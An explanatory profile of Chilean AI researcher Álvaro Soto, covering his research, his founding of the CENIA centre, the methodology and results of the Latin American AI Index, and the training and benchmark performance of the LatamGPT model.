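# Álvaro Soto on AI policy and safety from Chile and Latin America

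## Who is Álvaro Soto, and what is CENIA?

Álvaro Soto is a Chilean computer scientist and an associate professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in Santiago. He is the founding director of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which he ran from 2021 until the second half of 2026. CENIA does research, builds AI systems for companies and public bodies, and teaches people outside universities about AI. Under Soto, it also started the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which compares how ready the region's countries are for AI, and LatamGPT, a language model for the region. Soto is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio and reviews the science on AI's capabilities and risks.

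His views carry weight in Latin America mostly because of these posts. He is not a specialist in AI safety or policy. *Alvaro Marcelo Soto Arriaza*, his profile at ANID, Chile's national research agency, lists 38 articles and 29 conference papers, and none of the titles concerns regulation or alignment (making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values). The closest are a few about getting a system to explain its answers. So Soto talks about risk and government policy as an engineer who has built and sold AI systems, and as someone who had to keep a publicly funded centre going for five years.

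### An engineer's career

Soto earned an engineering degree at the Católica in 1993, specialising in electrical engineering, and a master's at Louisiana State University in 1996. He completed a doctorate in computer science in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, where he held a fellowship at the Robotics Institute. He joined the Católica's faculty that year and has stayed. A conference biography, TICAL's *Álvaro Soto* (2025), also lists research stays at the AI laboratories of Stanford and MIT, and a post at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia that does not appear in his ANID profile.

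The project list in that profile is a fair guide to what an AI researcher in Chile could get funded in the 2000s and 2010s. Mobile robots that find their way around buildings appear repeatedly. Other projects dealt with X-ray inspection of salmon fillets, the froth in flotation cells (used in processing ore), and cameras that watch over elderly people. One project used several cameras to measure how customers move through large stores, and another helped supermarkets decide how many checkouts to open.

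Soto also co-founded Zippedi, a company in the same line of work, whose robot scans supermarket shelves for price-label errors and misplaced products. In 2018 the newspaper El Mercurio gave Zippedi its Avonni national innovation prize for digital services, for what the citation called the first Chilean robot with AI to serve the retail industry. By 2025, according to TICAL, the company had operations in Chile, Colombia, the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. This international reach, rare for a Latin American robotics firm, gives Soto a commercial interest in how countries regulate AI, though a robot that reads price labels is very different from the systems that worry safety researchers.

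### Three papers

Much of Soto's early research concerned how a robot inside a building can work out where it is. The usual tool is a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about the robot's position, shifts them as the robot moves, and gives more weight to those that fit what its camera picks up. In the standard version, the programmer fixes the number of guesses beforehand. Soto's *Self Adaptive Particle Filter* (2005) let the filter change that number at each step, so that it does less computation when the robot's position is more certain.

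Fifteen years later, Soto came back to the problem of saving computation, this time with his student Cristóbal Eyzaguirre. Their paper *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning* (2020) uses MAC, a neural network that answers questions about a picture in a series of steps. At each step, MAC attends to one part of the question and one part of the image and updates a small memory. It takes the same number of steps for every question, which wastes computation on "is there a red cube?" and may not be enough for a question that chains five relations together. Eyzaguirre and Soto wanted the network to learn how many steps each question needs.

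The difficulty is that "stop now" is a yes-or-no decision, and networks learn by gradients, that is, by nudging each internal number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A yes-or-no switch gives them nothing to nudge. The method, DACT for short, replaces the switch with a fading weight. At step n the network produces an answer yₙ (a probability for each possible reply) and a number hₙ between 0 and 1, which is low when the network has little left to add. The running product of these numbers is

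pₙ = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ, with p₀ = 1,

and the accumulated answer aₙ mixes the new answer with the old one:

aₙ = pₙ₋₁ · yₙ + (1 − pₙ₋₁) · aₙ₋₁.

Suppose h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.2. The first step sets the answer. The second step gets a weight of 0.9 and nearly overwrites it. The third gets only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and since this product can never rise, no later step can get a larger weight. Every operation is a multiplication or an addition, so gradients pass through the whole chain.

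The training objective adds a penalty for computation, τ · (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N), to the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. Without this added term, training would not encourage the network to finish early. N is the maximum number of steps, and a larger τ pushes the network to use fewer of them.

In training, the network runs all N steps. In use, it can stop once the remaining steps could no longer change the result. With d steps left, the probability of the leading reply cannot fall below its current value times (1 − pₙ)ᵈ, and the runner-up's cannot rise by more than d · pₙ. For example, if the leader is at 0.90, the runner-up is at 0.05, eight steps remain and pₙ is 0.01, the leader keeps at least 0.83 and the runner-up reaches at most 0.13. The network can then stop, and its reply is guaranteed to be the same one it would have given after all N steps.

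Eyzaguirre and Soto tested this on CLEVR, a standard dataset of questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. The adaptive network came close to the accuracy of the fixed-step one with markedly fewer steps. When they raised the maximum number of steps, it beat their best fixed-step version. The work is now dated, since CLEVR is a toy world and the networks were tiny by later standards. Researchers have since taken up the question of how much computation to use on a problem with language models, which can write out a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before they answer.

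A third strand deals with forgetting, where a network that learns a new task tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. In *Optimizing Reusable Knowledge for Continual Learning via Metalearning* (2021), Julio Hurtado, Alain Raymond-Sáez and Soto used a shared store of weights for all tasks and trained a mask for each task to select the weights it needs. New tasks add to the store but mostly preserve its old contents, and the network forgot almost nothing on the image benchmarks they used.

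All three papers are about getting more out of limited computing time or memory. This is the kind of work people do in a laboratory that cannot simply buy more machines, though deriving a policy from it would be too simple.

### How CENIA came about

In March 2019, the Chilean Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation, chaired by Senator Guido Girardi, convened a technical working group. Soto was one of its twelve members, most of them university professors. The group's text, Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019), came out in September with the subtitle "the urgency of developing a strategy".

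The group concluded that Chile had too few AI researchers to build national graduate programmes around. Its research system rewarded journal articles, while the field publishes mainly at conferences, which respond to submissions in months rather than years. Schools had scattered AI programmes but no general one. Many start-ups that advertised AI applied it rather than developing it, and some reproduced what foreign suppliers already sold. The group also wanted a national infrastructure to connect the universities' isolated efforts.

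The group then listed half a dozen social concerns, several of which regulators still debate. It warned of lost jobs, automated decisions about people, human bias carried over through the data, and systems too opaque for anyone to understand. It asked for explainable systems and opposed data monopolies without democratic control. The document doesn't show who wrote which part, so it is evidence of little more than what Soto was willing to put his name to in 2019.

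That same September, the science ministry convened twelve experts of its own to help draft a national policy, then added two academics who had led the writing of the Senate text. More than 8,000 people joined the consultation during 2020 through regional meetings, self-organised groups and online seminars, and 209 people and organisations commented on the first draft. President Sebastián Piñera's government approved the National AI Policy by decree on 20 September 2021, and the official gazette published the decree on 3 December as *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Diario Oficial, 2021).

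The policy guides ministries and agencies, but it is not a law and puts no duties on companies. Its case for acting relies heavily on the fear of being left behind. The drafters cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would make the world economy 14% larger by 2030, with Latin America and the Caribbean getting only 5.4% of the gain. They also noted that the region had played little part in writing the ethical principles meant to govern AI. Soto later made both points himself.

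RedCLARA's *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* (2025), an interview by the organisation that links the region's academic computer networks, describes CENIA as created within the framework of this policy. That is accurate politically, but the money came through a competition for research funding. In 2021, Soto and his colleagues applied to ANID's programme for centres of excellence, which provides what Chileans call basal funding, core money to run an institution for several years rather than a single project. Twelve companies pledged support for the bid. The project record, ANID's *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (2021), lists the grant as running from 2021 to 2025.

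Registro Civil's *Certificado de Directorio de Persona Jurídica sin Fines de Lucro* (2026) dates CENIA's registration as a non-profit corporation to 8 February 2022, with Soto as president of the board. The neuroscientist Pedro Maldonado, another of the Senate's twelve, was also on that first board. CENIA is legally independent, but it began with a state grant and sends ANID financial statements every quarter. The "National" in its name describes its ambition and funding. The centre is not a government agency and cannot regulate anyone.

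### What the centre does, and on what money

Four universities sponsor CENIA: the Católica, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Each has a seat on the board, which also includes the centre's director, a member representing industry and another representing the principal researchers. Five outside advisers meet once a year, and four of them work wholly or partly for Google, IBM or Amazon.

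Research runs along five lines:

- deep learning for vision and language, Soto's own line when the centre opened
- neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic
- AI that borrows from the workings of the brain
- machine learning that builds in the laws of physics
- human-centred AI, which covers fairness, transparency and the effects of AI on society

The human-centred line is the nearest thing CENIA has to a safety programme. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023), its annual report for 2022, lists among the plans for this line a public register of the algorithmic systems that the Chilean state uses. Such a register concerns safety in the sense of accountability to citizens. The five lines do not include tests of whether a powerful model might deceive its makers or escape their control, which are central to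 the work of safety institutes elsewhere.

Most of the researchers are professors who keep their university jobs, and a smaller group works at the centre full time. ANID put the total at more than 150 professionals in a December 2024 fact sheet, *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*. In its 2022 report, the centre estimated that its members produce over 90% of Chile's AI research, which is not unreasonable given that four universities sponsor it.

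CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) reports that the centre produced 94 indexed publications in its third year, against a target of 44, and that more than half of its conference papers appeared at top-ranked venues. One team built a translator for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, two of Chile's indigenous languages, and another won a government competition with a project to detect and predict forest fires. A course for senior executives, backed by the Inter-American Development Bank, drew 840 applications, and 172 people finished it. Chilean law does not let CENIA award degrees, so it has to teach through courses like this one.

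The centre's work for industry started slowly. At the end of 2022, it had signed two contracts with its twelve partner companies and was negotiating seven more. The 2024 report recorded 15 industry contracts and 21 projects with companies, in fields such as health, transport, energy and farming.

The headline figures in that report need some care. The summary gives an audience of more than 80,000 for CENIA's 57 events, but the body of the report gives a little over 20,000. The rest comes from Congreso Futuro, a large science festival that the Senate committee organises and CENIA took part in. The report also describes the $644,000 from technology transfer inconsistently, as "27% of the total" in the summary and more than 27% of the basal income in the body.

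The two versions imply different budgets. If the sum is 27% of everything, CENIA's total budget that year was about $2.4 million. If it is 27% of the basal grant, the grant alone was about $2.4 million, and adding the transfer income and the outreach team's earnings of about $300,000 brings the total to roughly $3.3 million. Either way, CENIA is a small institution. It is also fragile, since the 2022 report has a whole chapter on the consequences of a budget cut in the centre's first full year.

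Those sums matter for LatamGPT. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and chatbots run on such models. Training one takes compute, the field's word for processing power, which comes mostly from graphics processors (GPUs), and the biggest models need far more of it than a centre with a few million dollars a year can pay for. CENIA has planned LatamGPT as an open model. Anyone may download an open model's parameters, the numbers it has learned in training, and adapt it to their own purposes, though its makers may still keep the training data or the code to themselves. In TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* (2025), an interview with Chile's public broadcaster that December, compute and data were among the challenges he discussed for the year ahead. (CENIA is the editorial partner of the programme that interviewed him, so it was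 friendly ground.)

### His present post

Soto no longer directs CENIA. The newspaper Diario Financiero still called him its director on 5 June 2026, in the interview *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA y fundador de Zippedi* (Silva, 2026). On 30 October, the same paper published *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia* (Zecchetto, 2026), about the plans of the centre's new director, Pablo Barceló. The handover therefore took place between those dates, and the accurate title for Soto since then is "founding director".

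Barceló was one of CENIA's two principal researchers in neuro-symbolic AI from the early days and sat on its first board with Soto. His plans, as Zecchetto reported them, suggest continuity: a new version of LatamGPT, a network of regional centres that share their AI capacity, more GPU servers, and a "venture studio" to launch start-ups.

Two of Soto's other titles are harder to date. The board elected in February 2022 has a five-year term, which would keep him as its president until February 2027. The registry has recorded no change to the board since that election, but it would not show whether he left early. The programme for the index's 2025 launch, ECLAC's *Third Edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index to Be Presented* (2025), lists him as "ILIA Director, CENIA", but an undated CENIA staff page, *Training and Education*, lists Rodrigo Durán, the centre's manager,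 as the index's executive director.

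## How far behind is Latin America, according to his index?

ILIA scores each country from 0 to 100 every year. CENIA produces it with ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Soto coordinated the 2025 edition with six colleagues from the two institutions.

Latin America is far behind in computing hardware but hardly behind in everyday use of AI. The 2026 edition of the index adds five countries from outside the region for comparison, and they have on average about 29 times as many GPUs per million people, according to *ILIA 2026*, a report by the Argentine technology news site Canal-AR. The region makes 14% of the world's visits to AI websites, which is more than its share of internet users, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025).

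The country scores are less helpful here than those two figures because they mostly compare Latin American countries with each other. Soto reportedly said in 2025 that the gap with richer regions is widening, but ILIA does not yet include the data needed to test that.

### How a country gets its score

Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, published the full method for the 2025 edition. The team starts with more than 100 raw measures, which it calls sub-indicators. They include the share of people with 5G coverage, the number of AI papers and the existence of a data protection law. The team divides many of the counts by population, so that Brazil does not win simply by being big. It then puts each measure on a common scale:

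score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the group. In April 2025, visits to AI websites per internet user ranged from 1.1 in Venezuela to 6.0 in Peru. Chile had 4.3, so it would score 100 × (4.3 − 1.1) / (6.0 − 1.1), or about 65. The team reverses the scale when a lower value is better, as with the price of broadband.

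A score of 100 on such a measure therefore means "best in the region", which may still be poor by world standards. In 2026, Argentina scored 100 for ordinary processor capacity per inhabitant, although the region has little computing power. Outside organisations supply a few measures already scored from 0 to 100, and these seem to keep their original values. Chile led the region on the availability of public data in 2025 with only 66 points.

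The team averages the sub-indicators into 23 indicators, then combines those into nine groups and the groups into three dimensions. The table shows Chile's results for 2025.

| Dimension and its weight | Group | Weight in the dimension | Chile's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors (40%) | Infrastructure | 45% | 63.81 |
| | Data | 25% | 65.77 |
| | Talent | 30% | 66.75 |
| Research, development and adoption (35%) | Research | 40% | 82.18 |
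| | Innovation and development | 30% | 50.15 |
| | Adoption | 30% | 65.79 |
| Governance (25%) | Vision and institutions | 50% | 94.44 |
| | International links | 20% | 62.50 |
| | Regulation | 30% | 78.39 |

Chile's infrastructure score comes from connectivity (82.10, with half the weight), computing (37.21, a quarter) and devices (53.84, a quarter), which gives 63.81. The dimension score for enabling factors is then

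0.45 × 63.81 + 0.25 × 65.77 + 0.30 × 66.75 = 65.18.

The same steps give 67.65 for research, development and adoption, and 83.24 for governance. The total is

0.40 × 65.18 + 0.35 × 67.65 + 0.25 × 83.24 = 70.56,

which is exactly the score that the team published.

Each indicator's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories that contain it. Computing counts for 4.5% (0.40 × 0.45 × 0.25), less than the quality of a country's national AI strategy, which counts for 6.25%. Laws specifically about AI count for 0.75%. Most of the governance score reflects whether a country has strategies, institutions, laws and seats in international bodies, so a high score is not evidence that anyone in the country tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

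### From 12 countries to 20

The first edition of CENIA's index came out in August 2023 and covered 12 countries. The second, ILIA (2024), and the third, in 2025, each covered 19. CENIA and ECLAC presented the fourth edition on 20 October 2026, adding Trinidad and Tobago as the 20th country. It has 126 sub-indicators and also includes five countries from outside the region, Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore.

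The biggest change of approach came in 2025. In the foreword to *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, the English version of that year's report, Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) describe it as a move from measuring how prepared countries are to measuring how much they use AI. In 2024, the adoption score was based 60% on industry and 40% on government. In 2025, the team gave 25% each to industry, government, generative AI apps and visits to AI websites. It had no official statistics on AI use, so it used data on apps and web traffic instead.

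This was an improvement, because the industry indicator measures things only loosely related to AI, such as the share of workers in high-technology sectors and the weight of advanced manufacturing in the economy. In 2025, Venezuela ranked third in the region on that indicator but last for AI web traffic. The new data are also biased, though. Text generation made up 69% of the region's visits to AI sites and the automation of business processes only 6%, so the adoption score now largely reflects how much people use chatbots.

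The change in weights also affected the scores. With the 2024 weights, Chile's 2025 adoption score would have been 51.4 instead of 65.8, and its total about 1.5 points lower. Venezuela's adoption score would have been 49.0 instead of 35.2.

### The results for 2026

Chile came first with 71.4 points, followed by Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67.0. The team calls these three "pioneers". Ten "adopters" follow, from Colombia (56.8), Costa Rica (56.0) and Argentina (55.6) down to Trinidad and Tobago (35.5). The other seven, the "explorers", are Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras and Venezuela.

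Among large companies, 27.6% use AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized companies and 6.8% of small ones. Uruguay leads in all three groups, according to the telecoms news site TeleSemana (2026). These figures are a better guide to economic use than web traffic, and they suggest that most Latin American firms have not started using AI.

**Strategies and money.** Of the 20 countries, 17 (85%) have national AI strategies, but only Brazil and Colombia have given theirs a budget. Chile scored 94.44 for vision and institutions, even though Soto and colleagues noted in the 2025 edition that its policy specifies no total budget.

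**Computing.** Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPUs and 92% of its GPU processing capacity, according to Canal-AR. This distinction fits the 2025 method, which treats the number of GPUs and their combined speed as separate sub-indicators. Press reports give one figure or the other as Brazil's share of GPU capacity. TeleSemana confused the two figures. It also reported the 29-fold gap in GPUs as a comparison with Germany alone, while Canal-AR gives it as an average for the five outside countries. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) used the 92% figure in its headline.

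Neither percentage necessarily covers all the GPUs in Brazil or the region. In 2025, the team took its data mainly from SCALAC, a network of academic supercomputing centres, and a separate sub-indicator covered the commercial cloud. If the 2026 count works the same way, Brazil's share is mostly a share of research machines. In 2025, the team also had to estimate some GPU numbers from other hardware details and ran out of time to include three Brazilian clusters. Even so, Brazil is clearly dominant. Its high-performance machines had a capacity of more than 121,000 teraflops that year (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second), compared with 8,582 in Argentina and 7,235 in Mexico, according to ILIA. Chile, despite its first places, was below the regional average on both GPU measures.

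All 20 countries in the index now have master's programmes in AI, and 14 have doctorates, up from eight of 19 the year before, according to ILIA's *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). AI is on the school curriculum in 11 countries, up from six. About 65% of countries have at least one specialised research centre, up seven percentage points from the previous edition. Argentina was losing more professionals with AI skills than it gained in 2022, but by 2025 the two numbers were about equal.

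Women make up 24.8% of the region's AI researchers, although their scientific productivity is above the general average. In 2025, Chile had one of the lowest shares of women among authors of AI papers, at 18%.

About 80% of people in the region use the internet, but 5G reaches only 28% on average. A basic fixed broadband plan costs 4.7% of monthly income per head, and 85% of the countries exceed the recommended international limit of 2%.

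### Is the gap really widening?

In 2025, Soto reportedly believed that Latin America had made real progress but lacked urgency and was falling further behind richer regions.

The first part is well supported because the region has added doctorates, school courses and research centres, though the extra country in 2026 makes the comparison slightly inexact. Pablo Barceló, Soto's successor at CENIA, said at the 2026 launch that the region was much more mature than four years earlier but still had large gaps.

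The budget figures support the judgement that governments lack urgency, because a government that writes a strategy but sets aside no money for it probably doesn't consider it urgent. In *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, Soto, Durán and colleagues (2025) put their finding on governance under the heading "mucho plan y poca acción" (a lot of planning and little action).

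The third part, that the gap is widening, is much harder to support. It would take at least two measurements of both sides, and ILIA has only one because it included no outside countries until 2026. The earlier scores can't fill in for the missing years, because the scale is mostly relative to the region's own best and worst. The regional average rose from 39.2 in 2024 to 43.0 in 2025, but that could be because weaker countries moved closer to the regional leaders or because the method changed. Neither would show whether the gap with countries like Germany had grown or shrunk.

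The size of the gap also depends on which outside countries are used for comparison. Singapore and Estonia are small states with advanced digital governments, and the group leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The five countries can still show that even Chile, the regional leader, is far behind. In the La Tercera article *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, Corvalán (2026) reported important gaps with them in infrastructure, research and adoption. Antonia Moreno, ILIA's executive secretary, said Chile falls short of Singapore in education, according to Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026). However, these comparisons all measure the gap at a single point in time.

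Whether the gap is "widening" also depends on how it is measured. Suppose the region went from 1 GPU per million people to 2, while the outside countries went from 29 to 40. The region would seem to be catching up if measured by the ratio, which would fall from 29 to 20, but falling behind if measured by the difference, which would grow from 28 to 38. Testing Soto's claim requires choosing one of these measures, then comparing the same count of GPUs in two different years. The 2027 edition could provide the second count if the team keeps its method and its comparison countries.

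The other data are mixed. The region's 14% share of global visits to AI sites and ECLAC's finding that it ranks third in the world for downloads of generative AI apps count against any claim that Latin Americans are slow to take up AI, though the 14% figure is a single snapshot. Soto's claim is least plausible for ordinary people's use of AI and most plausible for the capacity to build it, since the largest investments in computing are going elsewhere. He may well be right about the capacity to build AI, but his own index does not show it.

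At the launch in October 2026, Soto said AI is one more part of a computing revolution that began 80 years ago, and he asked the audience to think about how the region teaches people to live with it.

### How far to trust the ranking

CENIA, a Chilean centre, has now ranked Chile first four times. Its members produce most of Chile's AI research, so it is partly grading its own output, a more specific conflict of interest than national pride. Research makes up 14% of the total score and covers AI papers, active researchers and appearances at top conferences. In 2025, research accounted for about 6.5 of the 27.6 points by which Chile beat the regional average.

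There are still good reasons to take the result seriously. Three ECLAC officials were among the seven coordinators in 2025, and the European Union paid for the work. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helped to find and check data, and had ten days to comment on the draft. The team also published many results unflattering to Chile, including twelfth place on the industry indicator and tenth on cybersecurity. Most importantly, anyone can redo the arithmetic. ECLAC's involvement is not a complete guarantee, though, because the methods volume carries a notice that it did not go through formal editorial review and that the opinions are the authors' own.

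The weights are a matter of choice, but changing those of the three main dimensions would not easily move Chile out of first place. In 2025, Chile came first on two dimensions and second on governance, so another country could pass it only if governance counted for more. Choices within each dimension could matter more. Giving computing more weight would help Brazil, as would measuring total capacity instead of capacity per person, and Brazil trailed Chile by only three points in 2026.

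The 2024 scores also contained several spreadsheet errors, which Soto and colleagues found while preparing the 2025 edition. The team had left conference papers out of the research score and wrongly included research in the score for innovation and development. It had also divided some countries' numbers of unicorns (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) by the wrong populations. The corrections lowered Chile from 73.07 to 70.19 and Brazil from 69.30 to 64.27. Chile's lead grew from 3.8 points to 5.9, so the errors had not favoured Chile over Brazil.

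The published correction contains odd scores for unicorns. Uruguay and Cuba had none, but Uruguay gets 52.84 points and Cuba gets 39.27, the same as Brazil, which had 17. This may be a misprint in the table rather than a calculation error, and one sub-indicator barely affects the total score.

The data also has gaps, which the team fills mainly by using regression to predict each missing value from related measures. They run five rounds of this, and staff choose the round in which the value has settled and looks consistent with the rest. Some of the predictors are weak. For example, the only one listed for a missing score on English skills is the country's total population.

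A second method fills missing data with the value from the country with the closest income per head. The team's table lists Venezuela's income per head as $15,944, higher than Mexico's and Argentina's, which looks like a figure from before Venezuela's economic collapse. The method would therefore fill a gap in Venezuela's data with Costa Rica's value, or with Chile's if Costa Rica's were also missing.

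Scores from different years are hard to compare for the same reasons. The team warns on every country's card that the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, but describes Chile's rise of 0.37 points as an improvement. The main weights do seem to have stayed the same in 2026, since applying the 2025 formula to Argentina's three dimension scores (52.7, 48.4 and 70.3) gives its published total of 55.6.

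The corrections to the 2024 edition, the largest of which moved a country by five points, give a rough idea of how large the index's errors can be. Colombia, Costa Rica and Argentina were within 1.2 points of each other in 2026, so their order could easily be different. Uruguay's ten-point lead over Colombia is much harder to attribute to error.

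## What does he want Latin America to do together?

Soto wants Latin American countries to pool their data and computing power, build AI together and publish the results for anyone to use. LatamGPT is his attempt to show that this can work. Dozens of institutions across the region shared their data, but the resulting model is only slightly better at questions about Latin America than the American model it was built on, and it does worse on most general tests.

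### The case for openness

In the 2025 RedCLARA interview, Soto argued that Latin America's own approach should be cooperation and open sharing. He began by describing what other regions do. The United States protects and rewards its big technology companies. China combines state protection with extensive access to data, and shares some of its work openly to catch up. Europe relies on regulation and "AI factories", publicly backed computing centres.

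Soto thinks cooperation is easier in Latin America than it might be elsewhere, because the countries share languages, a history, and problems in areas such as education and security. He argues that they also need each other, since none of them can supply alone the computing power that large models require. He argues for openness on the grounds that AI advanced so quickly over the past two decades because companies and universities gave away their tools and data. For example, Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch are free software packages that researchers everywhere use to build neural networks.

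Soto and colleagues included a longer version of this history in an unsigned essay in the 2025 index. Soto has said he did the analysis with Omar Florez, the Peruvian researcher who leads LatamGPT's pre-training. According to the essay, technology companies guarded their methods closely in the 1990s. In the 2000s, Google, Microsoft and Facebook began to publish software, largely because talented young researchers were leaving employers who kept their work secret. The companies then found that outsiders helped improve what they had published. More recently, the commercial success of AI has brought much of the secrecy back.

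This is good evidence that openness speeds up a whole field, but weaker evidence that it helps a region that is behind, because the companies that published their tools already had the researchers and the machines. China is a closer parallel. DeepSeek and Alibaba release strong open models while trying to catch up with American companies, but the Chinese state invests heavily in the sector. The essay accepts that openness is not enough and calls for sustained public funding, shared datasets, and regional computing centres that universities and small companies can use.

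Soto told RedCLARA that he hopes AI will make everyone in Latin America happier and more prosperous, and that he is not particularly concerned about whether the region becomes a global superpower. By that standard, LatamGPT needs to be useful to people, even if it doesn't beat the best models in the world.

### What LatamGPT is made of

CENIA started the Latam GPT project in October 2023. Chile and 15 other countries presented it on 10 February 2026, with President Gabriel Boric attending, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026). The model appeared online on 29 May, according to *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026), a page from Featherless, a company that hosts open models.

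The LatamGPT team built its model by taking Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, and training it further on text from the region. The team's model card, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), puts this text at about 297 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The text covers 20 countries and territories and comes from an alliance of more than 75 institutions. Llama had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the regional text makes up roughly 2% of LatamGPT's total training text.

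The team asked universities, libraries, ministries and foundations for much of this text, and signed agreements with them instead of simply copying websites. The team hoped for 100 gigabytes and got more than 900. Some of this material was never on the public web, so other models are unlikely to have been trained on it. A separate team removed personal details, duplicates and offensive content.

Some of the corpus may not have come from partners. In 2025, the project's head of data counted about 200 billion tokens from partnerships, well short of the final total. Florez also mentions synthetic data (text written by another model) in *Latam GPT* (2026), his slides for a conference in Lima. The team was still promising a catalogue of the data and a technical report when it released the model.

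The project had cost close to $3 million by the time of the 2025 index, about as much as CENIA's total income in 2024. Most of the money came from CENIA itself, and the rest came from CAF (the region's development bank) and others. Amazon supplied the main servers for training, and some of the work ran on smaller machines in Chile.

These figures weaken one step in Soto's argument, the claim that no country can do this alone. Florez estimates that a single training run for a model of 671 billion parameters, almost ten times the size of LatamGPT, costs about $13 million. That excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and the leading labs spend far more, but a mid-sized country could still afford it. Soto's claim is true of the most advanced models but not of one like LatamGPT. A Chilean centre largely paid for LatamGPT and trained it mostly on rented American machines, and the other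 countries' text was the part Chile could not have produced alone.

### How to retrain someone else's model

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. For each token, training applies a penalty of

−log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "In Chile, a *completo* is a hot dog", and suppose the model has read as far as "hot". If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. If it gives "dog" only 0.01, because it has rarely come across Chilean fast food, the penalty is 4.6. Training then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make "dog" more likely next time.

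Training from scratch starts with random parameters. LatamGPT's team used continued pre-training, which applies the same procedure to a finished model with new text. The saving is easy to estimate, because the number of calculations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

For LatamGPT, this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take almost seven times as many. Florez estimates the cost at $360,000 for continued pre-training and $1.2 million for training from scratch. He also estimates that continued pre-training takes six days on 128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, but this assumes that every chip runs close to its advertised maximum, so the real run probably took a good deal longer.

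New training can make a model forget what it learned before, a problem Soto's laboratory had studied in much smaller networks. Florez's slides show accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, falling from 73% to 63%. His team tried the two usual remedies, making smaller adjustments to the model and mixing in some of the old kind of material, using science and mathematics texts. It also split the training into two phases, the first with about 240 billion tokens of general text and the second with 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and questions with answers.

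The team then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good replies. Florez lists a third stage, alignment, which trains a model to prefer better answers. The model card describes only the first two stages, so version 1.0 seems to have been released without alignment. The team leaves filters and monitoring to whoever builds a product on the model, and advises against using it without extra controls in areas such as health, education or justice.

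### What the extra training achieved

The team published no test scores with the model. Vladimir Araujo, who has co-written a paper with Soto, tested it and published the results in *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026). He compared LatamGPT with the original Llama and with two newer open models less than half its size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the tests were in Spanish, and higher scores are better.

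| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Emotional reasoning (EQ-Bench) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |
| Latin American culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

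Gemma scored worse than guessing on the medical exams, and Araujo thinks a fault in the test is the cause. The other results are fairly clear. LatamGPT gained 1.9 points on local culture and lost almost 16 on academic reasoning. Araujo blames forgetting for the losses. That is plausible, given what Florez's team saw, but weak fine-tuning may also have played a part, because the scores don't separate the two stages of training.

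The case for LatamGPT depends on CHOCLO, a test that CENIA's team made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The test has more than 100,000 questions about things like food, geography and public figures, so a gain of 1.9 points is unlikely to be chance. But another AI model marked the answers, and the same project produced both the test and the model that came top.

Model size is a likelier explanation for the newer models' poor results on CHOCLO than Araujo's, which is that their training data lacked the relevant facts. A bigger model can store more obscure facts. Araujo's account also makes Llama's score hard to explain, because Llama had no extra regional training either and still beat Gemma by 6.3 points, most of LatamGPT's 8.2-point lead.

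### Is it worth doing?

An obvious objection to LatamGPT is that strong general models already handle Spanish and Portuguese. Its promoters reply that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the text used to train large models, and Portuguese about 2%. But if the 4% figure holds for Llama, its 15 trillion training tokens include 600 billion in Spanish, twice the size of LatamGPT's whole corpus.

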